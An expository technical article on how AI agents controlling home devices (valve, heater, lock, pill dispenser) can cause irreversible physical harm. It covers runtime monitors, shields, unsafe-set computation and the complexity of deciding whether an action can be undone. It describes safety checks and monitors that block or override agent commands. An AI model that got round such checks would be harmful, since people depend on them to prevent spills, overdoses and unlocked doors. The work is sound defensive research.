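# Irreversible physical actions by AI agents, and the problem of modelling physical state to verify them

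## How an agent's command becomes a physical change, and when the change cannot be undone

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses actions and issues them through software tools or device interfaces. Most of these actions change files, databases and messages, but agents now also operate heaters, valves, door locks, laboratory instruments and robots. Some of their physical actions are irreversible, meaning that no available sequence of further actions can restore the earlier physical condition with acceptable expense and effort and in time to matter. A person or program has to catch an irreversible mistake before the command runs, which requires predicting the command's effects with a model of the physical world that is accurate enough to trust and small enough to compute with. Database theory, automated planning, control engineering and the formal verification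 of software all address parts of this problem.

Suppose a person has given an agent control of four devices in their home. An electric heater draws power through a smart plug. A motorised valve fills a water tank. A motor drives the bolt of the front-door lock, and a dispenser drops pills into a tray, one dose at a time.

### From tool call to water in the tank

An agent's command starts as text. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in smart homes, gives the model a description of the home, the conversation so far, the user's request, and tools for querying devices, controlling them and creating automations. Under the benchmark's prompt, the model must act at once if the context identifies a single device, function and parameter, and otherwise ask one clarifying question. So if the resident of the example home says "top up the tank", the agent writes a call that names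 the valve and the function "open".

The call goes to a gateway (a hub or cloud service), which translates it into the device's protocol and passes it on. A controller in the valve receives the message and powers a motor. The motor is the actuator, the component that converts a command into a physical change. It opens the valve, and water runs into the tank if the supply has pressure and nothing blocks the pipe.

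The agent can now receive three kinds of feedback, which are easy to confuse. The earliest is an acknowledgement. Google's documentation for smart-home developers lists the replies a device service can give to a command, including SUCCESS, OFFLINE and PENDING. PENDING means that the command is queued and should succeed, so an agent that takes it to mean the valve is already open is mistaken. Even SUCCESS applies only to the command, not to the water level.

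The reported state is the entry that a later query will return. According to Google's *Query and execute* page, the device service sends this entry separately whenever the state changes, including when somebody flips a light switch by hand. For some devices the entry is a guess. *Classifying the Internet of Things*, a 2016 post from the open-source home-automation platform Home Assistant, describes "optimistic updates" for equipment that cannot report its state, such as anything with an infrared remote. The platform sends the command and records the new state as if the device had received it. If the device has no power, the record is wrong. The platform can mark such entries with the attribute assumed_state, which its *State and state object* page explains. For one brand of switch, the action *Set switch power tracked state* changes the record without sending the switch a signal.

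Newer devices report more. Matter is an industry standard for smart-home equipment, and Matter.js is a software implementation of it. The valve definitions that Matter.js generates from version 1.5.1 of the standard keep the target state and the current state in separate fields. The current state can be open, closed, transitioning, or null, meaning "not known". There are also codes for a blocked valve and for a leak. Some of this detail is lost before it reaches the agent, though. In a forum post, *Lock entity state for Matter NotFullyLocked?*, a Home Assistant user describes a lock that reports a half-engaged bolt as "not fully locked", which Home Assistant displays as "unlocked".

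The physical effect is the flow of water, which none of these fields measures. A valve can be open, as reported, while the pipe is dry. Tests on real equipment have measured gaps of this sort, so a safety check that reads only the device state checks the record without confirming the physical effect.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from Grid Robotics, turns the distinction into four questions for an agent to ask after every call. Did the system accept the request? Has execution ended? Is there evidence that the intended effect holds? Is that effect what the user wanted? In the roadmap's example, a robot's grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

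The roadmap also warns that a timeout is not evidence that an action did not run, so a retry can carry out the same action twice. Repeating a command to open a valve does no harm, but a pill dispenser that executes both a "lost" command and its retry releases a double dose. Delay is another risk because physical conditions can change while the agent deliberates. The roadmap quotes a measurement of 18.56 seconds per call for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it issued robot actions directly. A tank that was nearly full when the agent read its level may be overflowing by the time the agent decides to close the valve.

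### Gray's three kinds of action

Database engineers faced the problem of irreversible actions decades ago. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes transactions, groups of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. To cancel a half-finished transaction, the system must undo what it has already done. Gray divides actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as operations on a temporary file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, are those the system can and must undo. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on physical devices such as cash dispensers and airplane wings.

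A system can undo a protected action by using a log, which records what it needs to restore the old value. Gray illustrates this with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo the walk in, but it could not reverse his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray requires that a cancelled transaction leave no visible effects, including real actions, so a system that follows this rule must delay a real action until it is certain to complete the transaction. If a completed transaction turns out to be wrong, it can only be corrected by a further transaction that makes up for it, which Gray called a compensating transaction. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. Both points apply to the example home. A log can restore the gateway's entry for the valve, which is a protected object, but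 it can't remove the water from the floor. Rollback systems for homes have the same limit.

### Four classes for agents

Gray's category of real actions is too coarse for a home, because it groups switching on a lamp with dispensing a drug. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) classify actions more finely, for an agent whose user changes the request halfway through a task. They separate the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, and they classify each action by its effect on that state. The household examples in the table are additions to their scheme.

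| Class | Definition | Example from Zhai and colleagues | In the example home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action leaves the world as it was | Reading a file | Reading the tank level |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, then deleting it | Locking the door, then unlocking it |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee | Draining a tank that is slightly too full, at the price of the water |
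| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data without a backup | Releasing a dose that the resident then swallows |

Zhai and colleagues call the no-effect class "idempotent", which can confuse readers because in computing the word usually describes a command that changes nothing further when repeated. "Lock the door" is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the state of an unlocked door.

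Their central claim is that no planner, however capable, can avoid the cost of a compensable action or save a plan after an irreversible action that conflicts with it. This follows from the definitions, so its practical value depends on classifying each action correctly. They treat the class as a property of the agent's tools, known before a task starts, and they tested the scheme on simulated tools for jobs like planning events and booking travel. Actions on physical devices are harder to classify this way.

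*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) comes closer to addressing the difficulty. It sorts actions into five classes and puts changes to physical state under "hard to recover", for which it suggests asking a human each time. That is safe, but in a home the constant requests would soon become intolerable. The paper's three conditions for calling an action exactly restorable are more useful: somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the agent unlocks the front door by mistake and locks it again a minute later. It knew the earlier state and had the authority to restore it, and the lock now gives the same reading as before. But if a stranger walked in during that minute, the third condition has failed, and the stranger is now inside the locked house.

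They also tested how far a tool's name determines its class. They closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then used each browser's own function for reopening a closed tab. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich editor. The same "close tab" action could therefore be undone in some cases but not in others. These were software tests on a handful of made-up drafts, but if a single label does not fit every case of closing a tab, a single label is unlikely to fit every case of switching off a plug.

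### The same call, a lamp and a freezer

If an agent switches off a smart plug that powers a lamp, switching it back on ten hours later fully restores the earlier condition. If the plug powers a full freezer, switching it back on after ten minutes still restores everything that matters. But if the food has thawed and spoiled after ten hours, switching the freezer on will refreeze the food without making it fit to eat. The tool call and the device state are the same for the lamp and the freezer, so whether an action can be undone depends on the physical state in which it is taken and how long it is left to run, and can't be determined from the command alone.

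Planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how to reach goals through sequences of actions, already has part of this in its definitions. A state, in this field, is a complete list of values for the variables in a model, and the state space is the set of all states the model allows. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) makes the set of states an explicit part of what it means for an action to be reversible. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a budget. In the strong form of their definition, an action $a$ is reversible within budget $k$ if some set of recovery plans $\Pi_s$ guarantees a return to the starting state and satisfies

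$$\max_{s \in S_a,\; s' \in \delta(s,a)} \mathrm{worst}_s(\Pi_s, s') \le k$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of states under consideration in which the agent can take the action $a$, $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes the action may have in state $s$, and $\mathrm{worst}_s$ is the highest cost of any route by which the plan can lead back to $s$. In the paper's example of a shopping agent, adding an item to the cart is reversible within a budget of 1. If the agent places an order and the item has shipped, getting back to a full cart takes a return at cost 10, a new search and a new "add", for a total of at least 12. The item may go out of stock before each "add" completes, so the agent may have to search and try again any number of times, and the worst-case cost has no bound.

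Whether switching off the freezer is reversible in this sense depends on which variables the model contains. If the only variable is whether the plug is on or off, one command can reverse "off" for both the freezer and the lamp. The two cases differ only if the model includes the condition of the food. The model must also let the state change without any action by the agent, because a freezer warms up while nobody does anything. In Canonaco and colleagues' formalism, the state changes only when the agent acts.

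A crude formula for the warming is $T(t) = T_{room} - (T_{room} - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ measures how well the cabinet keeps its contents cold. In a room at 20 °C, contents that start at −18 °C reach 0 °C after about $0.64\,\tau$, which is a little under ten hours if $\tau$ is 15 hours and more than nineteen if it is 30. An estimate of $\tau$ that is off by a factor of two can thus move the point of no return by more than nine hours. Real food lasts longer than the formula predicts because melting ice absorbs a lot of heat, which the formula ignores.

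### Verification and runtime checks

Including the right variables can make a model very large, because each one multiplies the number of possible states. In the example home, the plug has two possible values, the valve three, the lock three and the dispenser 29, for 0 to 28 doses left. That makes 522 states, which a computer can list instantly. Adding the room temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 40 and the tank level in whole percentages raises the total to 2,161,602.

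A specification states precisely which behaviour is acceptable. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. For the dispenser, let $d$ mean "the dispenser releases a dose". The rule that at least six hours must pass between doses becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{(0,\,6h]}\,\neg d)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always", so the formula requires that whenever the dispenser releases a dose, it releases no other for the next six hours. Whether the next dose is allowed depends on when the dispenser released the last one, which a snapshot of the home does not show. The model therefore also needs a clock, and counting the minutes up to 360 increases the number of states from 2.2 million to about 780 million.

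Verification before deployment uses a model of the whole system to establish that no possible run violates the specification. This suits a fixed automation, such as "if the room falls below 18 degrees, turn on the heater", because the verifier can analyse the rule. A language-model agent has no fixed rule to analyse. Its next command depends on the conversation, so the verifier must either allow for any command or leave the agent out of the model. A runtime check tests one command, proposed or completed, against the specification while the system runs. It needs to look ahead only from the present state, but it has to answer quickly, and its information about the present state is mostly the device state, with all the faults described above.

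When a check runs matters as much as what it computes. The robotics roadmap divides every physical call into seven stages: propose, admit, dispatch, execute, confirm that execution has ended, verify the effect, and commit the progress. Only a check at the "admit" stage can prevent a tank from overflowing, because a check at "verify the effect" detects the overflow after it has happened. The roadmap concludes that safety enforcement for physical actions must come before the action and must not depend on the language model's own judgment. Some checks made before the action don't predict its result. The wrapper that *POLAR* (2026) evaluates, a guard for tool-calling agents, compares the proposed calls with the available current state and does not simulate the complete state that would follow.

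Evidence on such checks has to show both what a check can prevent and how good its model must be. A check can block a command to open the valve, but it cannot close a valve that has jammed open. Blocking a command may also do harm, for example by keeping the heater off on a freezing night. The model a check needs depends on the device. For the lamp, "on" and "off" are enough. For the freezer, the check needs a temperature and a fair estimate of $\tau$, and for the front door it would need to know who is standing outside.

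## What has been proved about blocking actions and undoing them

Computer scientists have proved a lot about which rules a runtime check can enforce by blocking commands. Most of these proofs come from software security, where the check monitors a program and can stop it. They need to be applied carefully to commands sent to a valve, because water can keep flowing after the monitor halts the program.

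A simplified version of the tank in the example home shows the difference. Suppose nobody draws water off, the water rises one level per step while the valve is open, and the tank spills at level 5. The valve is slow, so water keeps flowing in for two steps after a close command. The specification is that the tank never reaches level 5, and the obvious check accepts any state with the level below 5.

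That check accepts level 3 with the valve open. But if the agent sends the close command at level 3, the water still rises to 4 and then to 5. If the valve is open at level 4, the water spills on the next step whatever the agent does. The check therefore accepts two levels from which a spill is certain. If the agent sends the close command at level 2, the water stops at 4, so a correct check must force the command at level 2, when the tank is less than half full.

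### Halting, suppressing and inserting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and no later step can undo it. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "everyone who pays eventually gets the service" is not, because the service could still come no matter how long a customer has waited.

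"The tank never reaches level 5" is a safety property, so it passes this test. Schneider saw no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that halting the program can enforce a property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Halting can enforce the rule if it counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. In the tank, water likewise keeps flowing after the agent stops. If a monitor terminates the agent at level 2 with the valve open, nobody is left to close it and the tank spills.

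*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines edit automata, monitors that can not only halt a program but also suppress an action it attempts or insert one it did not. Such a monitor can withhold a series of actions while the program continues as if they had run, then release them all once the series turns out to be valid. Edit automata can enforce every safety property that is computable and permits the program to do nothing. They can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit".

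The tank needs insertion, since the monitor can then add the missing "close" command at level 2. Withholding works less well. Suppose the monitor treats "open" and "close" as a pair and withholds "open" until "close" arrives, while the agent waits for the water to reach level 2 before it sends "close". The valve never opens, so the water never rises and the agent waits forever. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem with email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the real reply, and then decide not to send it. They also warn that time-dependent actions may have a different effect if the monitor releases them later.

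Neither kind of monitor can take back what it has released. If $E(\sigma)$ is the monitor's output after the sequence of actions $\sigma$, then

$$\sigma \preceq \sigma' \;\Rightarrow\; E(\sigma) \preceq E(\sigma')$$

where $\preceq$ means "is a beginning of". *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) makes this condition part of the definition of an enforcer. The output can only grow. An edit automaton can send "close" after "open", but the water that came in between stays in the tank.

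### Events that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds Schneider's clock problem into the theory by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and ones it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login that would violate the policy. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because that violation occurs at a tick. In general, a monitor can enforce a policy in this way only if every violation can be traced to a controllable event after which no continuation would satisfy the policy.

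The rules for the example home divide in the same way. The six-hour gap between doses has the form of the login rule, so a monitor can enforce it by refusing a dose. "Turn on the heater within ten minutes if the room falls below 5 degrees" has the form of the delivery rule, so a monitor can't enforce it by blocking commands. The tank rule is harder to classify. After the valve opens, the rule can still be satisfied, but it can also be broken by rising water, which the monitor can observe but not block. A monitor that can only block commands would therefore have to keep the valve from opening, while one that can also insert commands can let the valve open and then close it in time.

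*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) points out that a monitor may be able to block an action but not insert it, or insert it but not block it. The paper sorts actions into four kinds, according to whether the monitor can do both, only insert, only block, or only observe. In the example home, a monitor could both block and insert valve commands. It could block a dose, but few people would want it to dispense one unprompted. It can only observe the resident turning the lock by hand. Khoury and Hallé give an extra delay as an example of something a monitor can insert but not remove.

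The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) treats the controlled system as a black box and inserts a needed event just in time if the system does not produce one. That would suit a slow language-model agent. If one step of the tank lasts ten seconds and the agent takes 18.56 seconds per call, the delay quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra, the water will have passed level 3 before the agent responds to a reading of level 2, so something faster has to send the close command.

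### Holding a command until it is safe

Gray's rule of delaying a real action until the transaction is certain to complete has a counterpart in fault-tolerant computing. In rollback recovery, a program regularly saves its state to storage as a checkpoint and restarts from a checkpoint after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, note that the outside world does not roll back with the program. Before releasing any output, the system must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, despite any later failure. This is called the output commit problem, and solving it delays the output and can slow the rest of the system.

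The method keeps the system's records consistent with what the system has done. After a crash, a bank's records still show that its cash machine paid out, but the method does not check whether the machine should have paid. The method also assumes that the outside world does not change during the delay. This holds for banknotes, which stay in the machine while the computer writes its log, but not for water rising in a tank through an open valve. If the system holds the close command for one step when the water is at level 2, the valve receives it at level 3 and the tank spills.

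Holding an "open" command does no such harm, because nothing moves while the valve is shut. Whether waiting is safe depends on the physical state, so a model for checking commands has to treat waiting as an action with its own results. Restoring a checkpoint afterwards does not solve the problem. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) rolled back an AI agent that had made a payment, and the agent paid again.

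### Computing the unsafe set backwards

A general method gives the correct check for the tank. The failure set contains the states that count as harm, here only the spill. The unsafe set contains the failure set and every other state from which no choice of commands is sure to avoid it. When the model has finitely many states, a computer can find the unsafe set by working backwards from the failure set.

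A state of the tank model consists of a level from 0 to 4 and a valve position. The valve can be open, shut, or closing with one step of inflow left. Together with the spill, that makes 16 states. The model allows these transitions, and any that reaches level 5 leads to the spill:

| Valve now | Command | Water | Valve next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Keep open | Rises one level | Open |
| Open | Close | Rises one level | Closing |
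| Closing | None has any effect | Rises one level | Shut |
| Shut | Keep shut | Stays level | Shut |
| Shut | Open | Rises one level | Open |

Let $F$ be the failure set and $\delta(s,a)$ the set of states that may follow when the agent gives command $a$ in state $s$. The computation starts with $U_0 = F$ and repeats

$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every command } a \text{ in } s,\ \delta(s,a) \cap U_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

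In words, a state joins the set if every command available in it could lead into the set.

1. The set starts with the spill alone.
2. In the first round, "level 4, open" joins, because both of its commands lead to the spill. So does "level 4, closing", where the last step of inflow is enough. "Level 4, shut" stays out, since the water can remain there indefinitely.
3. In the second round, "level 3, open" joins. Keeping the valve open leads to "level 4, open" and closing it leads to "level 4, closing", and both are now in the set.
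4. In the third round, "level 2, open" stays out, because closing leads to "level 3, closing" and from there to "level 4, shut". No other state joins either, so the computation ends.

The unsafe set has four members, and the check "level below 5" detects only one of them, the spill itself. Checking one step ahead is not enough either, because it would let the agent keep the valve open at level 2, where the next level is only 3. Detecting the spill from there requires checking three steps ahead. The backward computation finds the unsafe states without anyone choosing a number of steps in advance, and it always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one of finitely many states.

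If the valve's behaviour varies, the result is more cautious. Suppose inflow continues for either two or three steps after a close command. A command then has several possible outcomes, and one bad outcome is enough to count against it. "Level 2, open" joins the unsafe set and the check must force closing at level 1, although a spill from level 2 is no longer certain. (A real water level varies continuously, which calls for other methods.)

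### From the unsafe set to a shield

A shield is a runtime check that permits a command only if none of its possible outcomes lies in the unsafe set. With the original valve, the tank's shield permits both commands when the valve is open at level 0 or 1, but only "close" when it is open at level 2. It also blocks opening a shut valve at level 2 or above, since the next state would be "level 3, open". If the system starts outside the unsafe set, the shield always permits at least one command, because any state with no permitted command is itself in the unsafe set.

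*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield automatically for agents that learn by trial and reward. An algorithm takes a specification in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can behave. It turns both into finite automata and combines them into a game between the agent and its environment. It then computes the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe against every move the model allows the environment. All other states form the unsafe set.

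Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above level 93. The specification requires the level to stay below 100, and three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 but from 94 to 100.

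The shield can give the agent a list of permitted commands before it chooses, or replace an unsafe command afterwards. Replacing commands works even if the agent doesn't know the shield exists. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the specification, and that it forbids a command only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Neither proof depends on how the agent makes its choices, so both should apply to a language model.

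The shield's guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won by the agent, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. For example, if the pressure in the pipe rises and 3 litres a second flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres takes the level to 102. The shield would permit that command, and the theorem would still be true because the model excludes that rate of flow.

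Some shields accept a little risk. The tool described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks actions whose computed risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents in a simulated grid with lava still committed a few violations during training, while an agent without a shield kept committing them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) concludes that shielding has to scale better to larger problems, and splits the model into parts that a computer can work on in parallel. Shields for homes need to scale too, since the home model that counts the minutes between doses has 780 million states.

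### The cost of deciding whether an action is reversible

Reversibility is an attractive test for agents' actions because, unlike a shield, it doesn't require a list of harms to start from. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard that test is. In the paper, an action is reversible under a condition if, for every state that meets the condition and allows the action, some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly that state after the action is taken.

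Deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility by adding two actions. "Start" turns a special blank state into the problem's initial state, and "finish" turns any goal state back into the blank state. "Start" is then reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution.

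The result assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and that a reverse plan can be any length. The last assumption allows impractically long plans, since a home with 30 on-off variables has about a billion states and a reverse plan could visit most of them. Even when both tasks are limited to plans of polynomial length, checking reversibility is still harder than planning.

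Real devices sometimes fail to carry out a command. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to have several possible outcomes, but assumes that the agent always knows the complete current state. Deciding whether the agent might return to the state before the action is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is PSPACE-hard and also in PSPACE. Deciding whether the agent is sure to return is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

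The definition of "sure to get back" requires that a return stay possible at every point, so it allows any number of failed attempts. A valve that closes on only some attempts would count as reliably closable, even though each failed attempt lets more water into the tank.

Med and colleagues prove that when one policy must undo the action from every starting state, the complexity of the problem lies between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME, a class at least as large. They could not settle the exact complexity. The difficulty arises if, for example, an agent switches off a thermostat that was set to either 18 or 21 degrees, and the model records only "off". A policy that uses only the current state cannot determine which setting to restore. This is why Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state.

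Reversibility is harder still to decide in lifted planning, the most general setting, where one action description such as "open valve $x$" covers any number of objects. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, prove that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This is because the condition on the starting states may be any sentence of first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide for every such sentence whether it has a finite model. With a fixed list of objects, the problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed can grow exponentially. A home has a known list of devices, so the undecidability result does not apply to it.

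### Does the worst case matter in a small home?

The problem is easy when the states are few enough to list. The worst-case results measure difficulty against the length of the model's description, and a short description can stand for an enormous number of states. A standard algorithm goes through the transitions once and groups together all states that can reach one another. An action with only one possible outcome is reversible in a given state if the states before and after it belong to the same group. An ordinary computer can do this quickly for the example home, which has four devices and 2,161,602 states. Ten more on-off devices would raise the number of states to 2.2 billion, and another ten would raise it to over two trillion.

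The computer can often ignore most of the home when checking whether an action can be undone. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) studies actions that the same plan can undo in every state where they are available. It proves that if an action changes only variables that its precondition mentions, any such plan involves only those variables. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B along a one-way road. To check whether the truck can return, the algorithm looks for a route from B to A and ignores every package in the model. If no route exists, the drive is irreversible. Checking the front-door lock likewise requires no information about the tank.

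The shortcut fails when reversing an action depends on other conditions. In a second version of the truck example, each place has room for only one truck, so the truck can return only if the places along its route are free. Similarly, an overfull tank can be drained only if the drain is clear. For harder cases, Morak and colleagues (2020) propose incomplete algorithms that find reverse plans for some of the states. A cautious check could treat every other state as irreversible.

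The reply is largely right about complexity, because neither the tank nor the lock needs anything close to exponential time. But a quick answer still applies only to the model. If the model leaves out the food, the answer will still be that switching off the freezer is reversible.

### Allowing only reversible actions

If checking reversibility takes little computation in a small home, a simple rule is to let the agent take reversible actions and refuse the rest. This rule keeps the agent safe if it starts in a safe state, every action has only one possible outcome, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and failures are permanent. After a reversible action, the agent can get back to the safe state it started from. It could not get back from a permanent failure, so a reversible action never leads into the unsafe set.

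The tank violates the second assumption. It has no drain, so no command can lower the water, and every action that lets water in is irreversible. The rule would stop the agent from filling the tank at all, which is inconvenient but safe. Suppose, though, that the resident has opened the valve by hand and the water is at level 2 when the agent tries to close it. Closing the valve leads to level 4, and the model has no way to get from there back to level 2, so the rule blocks the command and the tank spills. Doing nothing was also irreversible, but a gate that checks commands one at a time doesn't check inaction.

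Designers of agents propose milder versions. *Parallax* (2026) has the system save its state before any destructive action so that it can roll back. It notes that this works only within the system's own domain, and calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside it. Waghmare and Sufi would also ask a human about physical changes. Under either proposal, a person would be asked about the close command and have less than one step to answer. Waghmare and Sufi also note that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. Similarly, an agent that restores an old thermostat setting can override a change the resident has made since.

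Also allowing compensable actions would make the rule less strict. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) shows that compensation leaves a database in a consistent state, though this may differ from the state that would have existed without the original transaction. For example, a shop that refunds a returned purchase may still have the stock it ordered to replace the item. The scheme also requires a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun. A database can retry the transaction until it succeeds, but draining an overfilled tank may be impossible because the drain is blocked.

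The two tests cover each other's gaps if the check first compares each command, and the option of doing nothing, with the unsafe set. At level 2, this comparison forces the valve to close, whether or not closing it is reversible. Reversibility is then a reason to prefer one remaining command over another, and it is most useful against harms that nobody thought to put in the failure set.

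## Computing which physical states are already unsafe

The tank's unsafe set was easy to compute because the model had only 16 states. The water level in a real tank varies continuously, as do temperature, speed and distance, so the possible states cannot all be listed. Rounding to whole degrees or percentages makes the number of states finite, but the rounded model may be wrong about the states closest to the limit. Control engineers use differential equations to describe how these quantities change, and compute the unsafe set from those equations.

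### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a model of a system with a finite number of modes and some quantities that change continuously. Each mode has an equation for how the quantities change in that mode. Each switch between modes can happen only when its condition is met, and may reset a quantity to a new value.

Suppose a thermostat runs the heater in the example home while it is 0 °C outside. The automaton has two modes and one continuous quantity, the room temperature $T$. With time in hours, the equations could be

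$$\text{off: } \frac{dT}{dt} = -\frac{T}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{on: } \frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{30 - T}{10}$$

The room drifts towards 0 degrees when the heater is off and towards 30 when it is on. The thermostat switches the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21. The room takes about 1.5 hours to cool from 21 to 18 and 2.9 hours to warm up again.

The standard question about such a model is whether the system, starting from given states, can ever enter some other set of states, such as "below 17 degrees". This is called reachability. Suppose the thermostat reads its sensor only every five minutes. After the room passes 18 degrees, it can cool by up to 0.15 degrees more before the heater starts. At the upper end, the overshoot is less than 0.08 degrees. A room that starts between 17.85 and 21.08 degrees therefore stays in that range forever and never falls below 17. This calculation covers infinitely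 many temperatures and runs of any length, which no series of tests could do.

### Which reachability questions a computer can settle

Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, so researchers have looked for restricted classes in which it is decidable.

The best-known class is timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. The only continuous quantities in a timed automaton are clocks that all run at the same speed. A switch can compare a clock with a fixed number or reset it to zero. Alur and Dill showed that the clock readings fall into finitely many groups whose members allow the same future behaviour, so a computer can search the groups instead of the individual readings. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach an unsafe state is PSPACE-complete. The six-hour rule for the pill dispenser fits this class because it needs only one clock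 that restarts at each dose.

Rectangular automata are more general, since each quantity can change at any rate between fixed bounds, such as 1 to 2 litres a second. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for these automata if every switch that changes the bounds on a quantity's rate also resets the quantity. Without that condition the problem is undecidable, even for models that add one stopwatch to ordinary clocks. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and keep its reading. Modelling a limit on a freezer's total hours without power would require one.

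Physical quantities rarely satisfy the reset condition. Closing a valve changes how fast the water rises, but the water stays at the level it has reached. The tank with a continuous level is therefore outside the decidable rectangular class. The thermostat is outside it for the same reason, and also because its temperature follows a curve. Some classes that allow curved motion are also decidable, but they require every quantity to be reset at every switch.

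Undecidability only rules out a program that handles every model. The thermostat can still be solved, as the calculation above shows. Engineers often compute a somewhat larger set that contains every reachable state. If this set does not overlap the failure set, the modelled system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive.

Unlike the thermostat, which follows a known rule, an agent may send any command, so a runtime check needs to identify the states from which the system can still be kept safe.

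### A value for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number that shows whether failure can still be avoided. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) uses it in a racing simulator to build a safety filter, a program that corrects the driver's steering and braking when the car would otherwise crash. The method starts from a margin function $h$, which is negative exactly in the failure set. For a robot that drives towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance left to the wall.

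The value function $V$ gives the smallest margin the system will ever have from a state onwards if it takes the best possible actions from now on. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\, h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum picks the action with the best future. The minimum ensures that a failure now still counts, however well things go later.

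Since $V$ appears on both sides, a computer can solve for it by starting with $V = h$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state until the values stop changing. This is the backward computation from the tank example, with a number for each state instead of a label. A final value of $V(s) \ge 0$ means that some sequence of actions keeps the system out of the failure set forever, and the states with $V(s) < 0$ form the unsafe set.

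Wind, a slippery floor or another person may also affect the next state. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, treats such disturbances as an opponent that always makes the worst move within given bounds. The value is then the margin that the system can secure against this opponent. (Borquez counts $V = 0$ as unsafe, which makes a difference only on the boundary.)

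### A robot that brakes before a wall

A robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} = \frac{2^2}{8} = 0.5 \text{ m}$$

If $d$ is the distance to the wall, the best the robot can do is brake at full strength, which leaves it $d - v^2/8$ from the wall. So $V(d,v) = d - v^2/8$.

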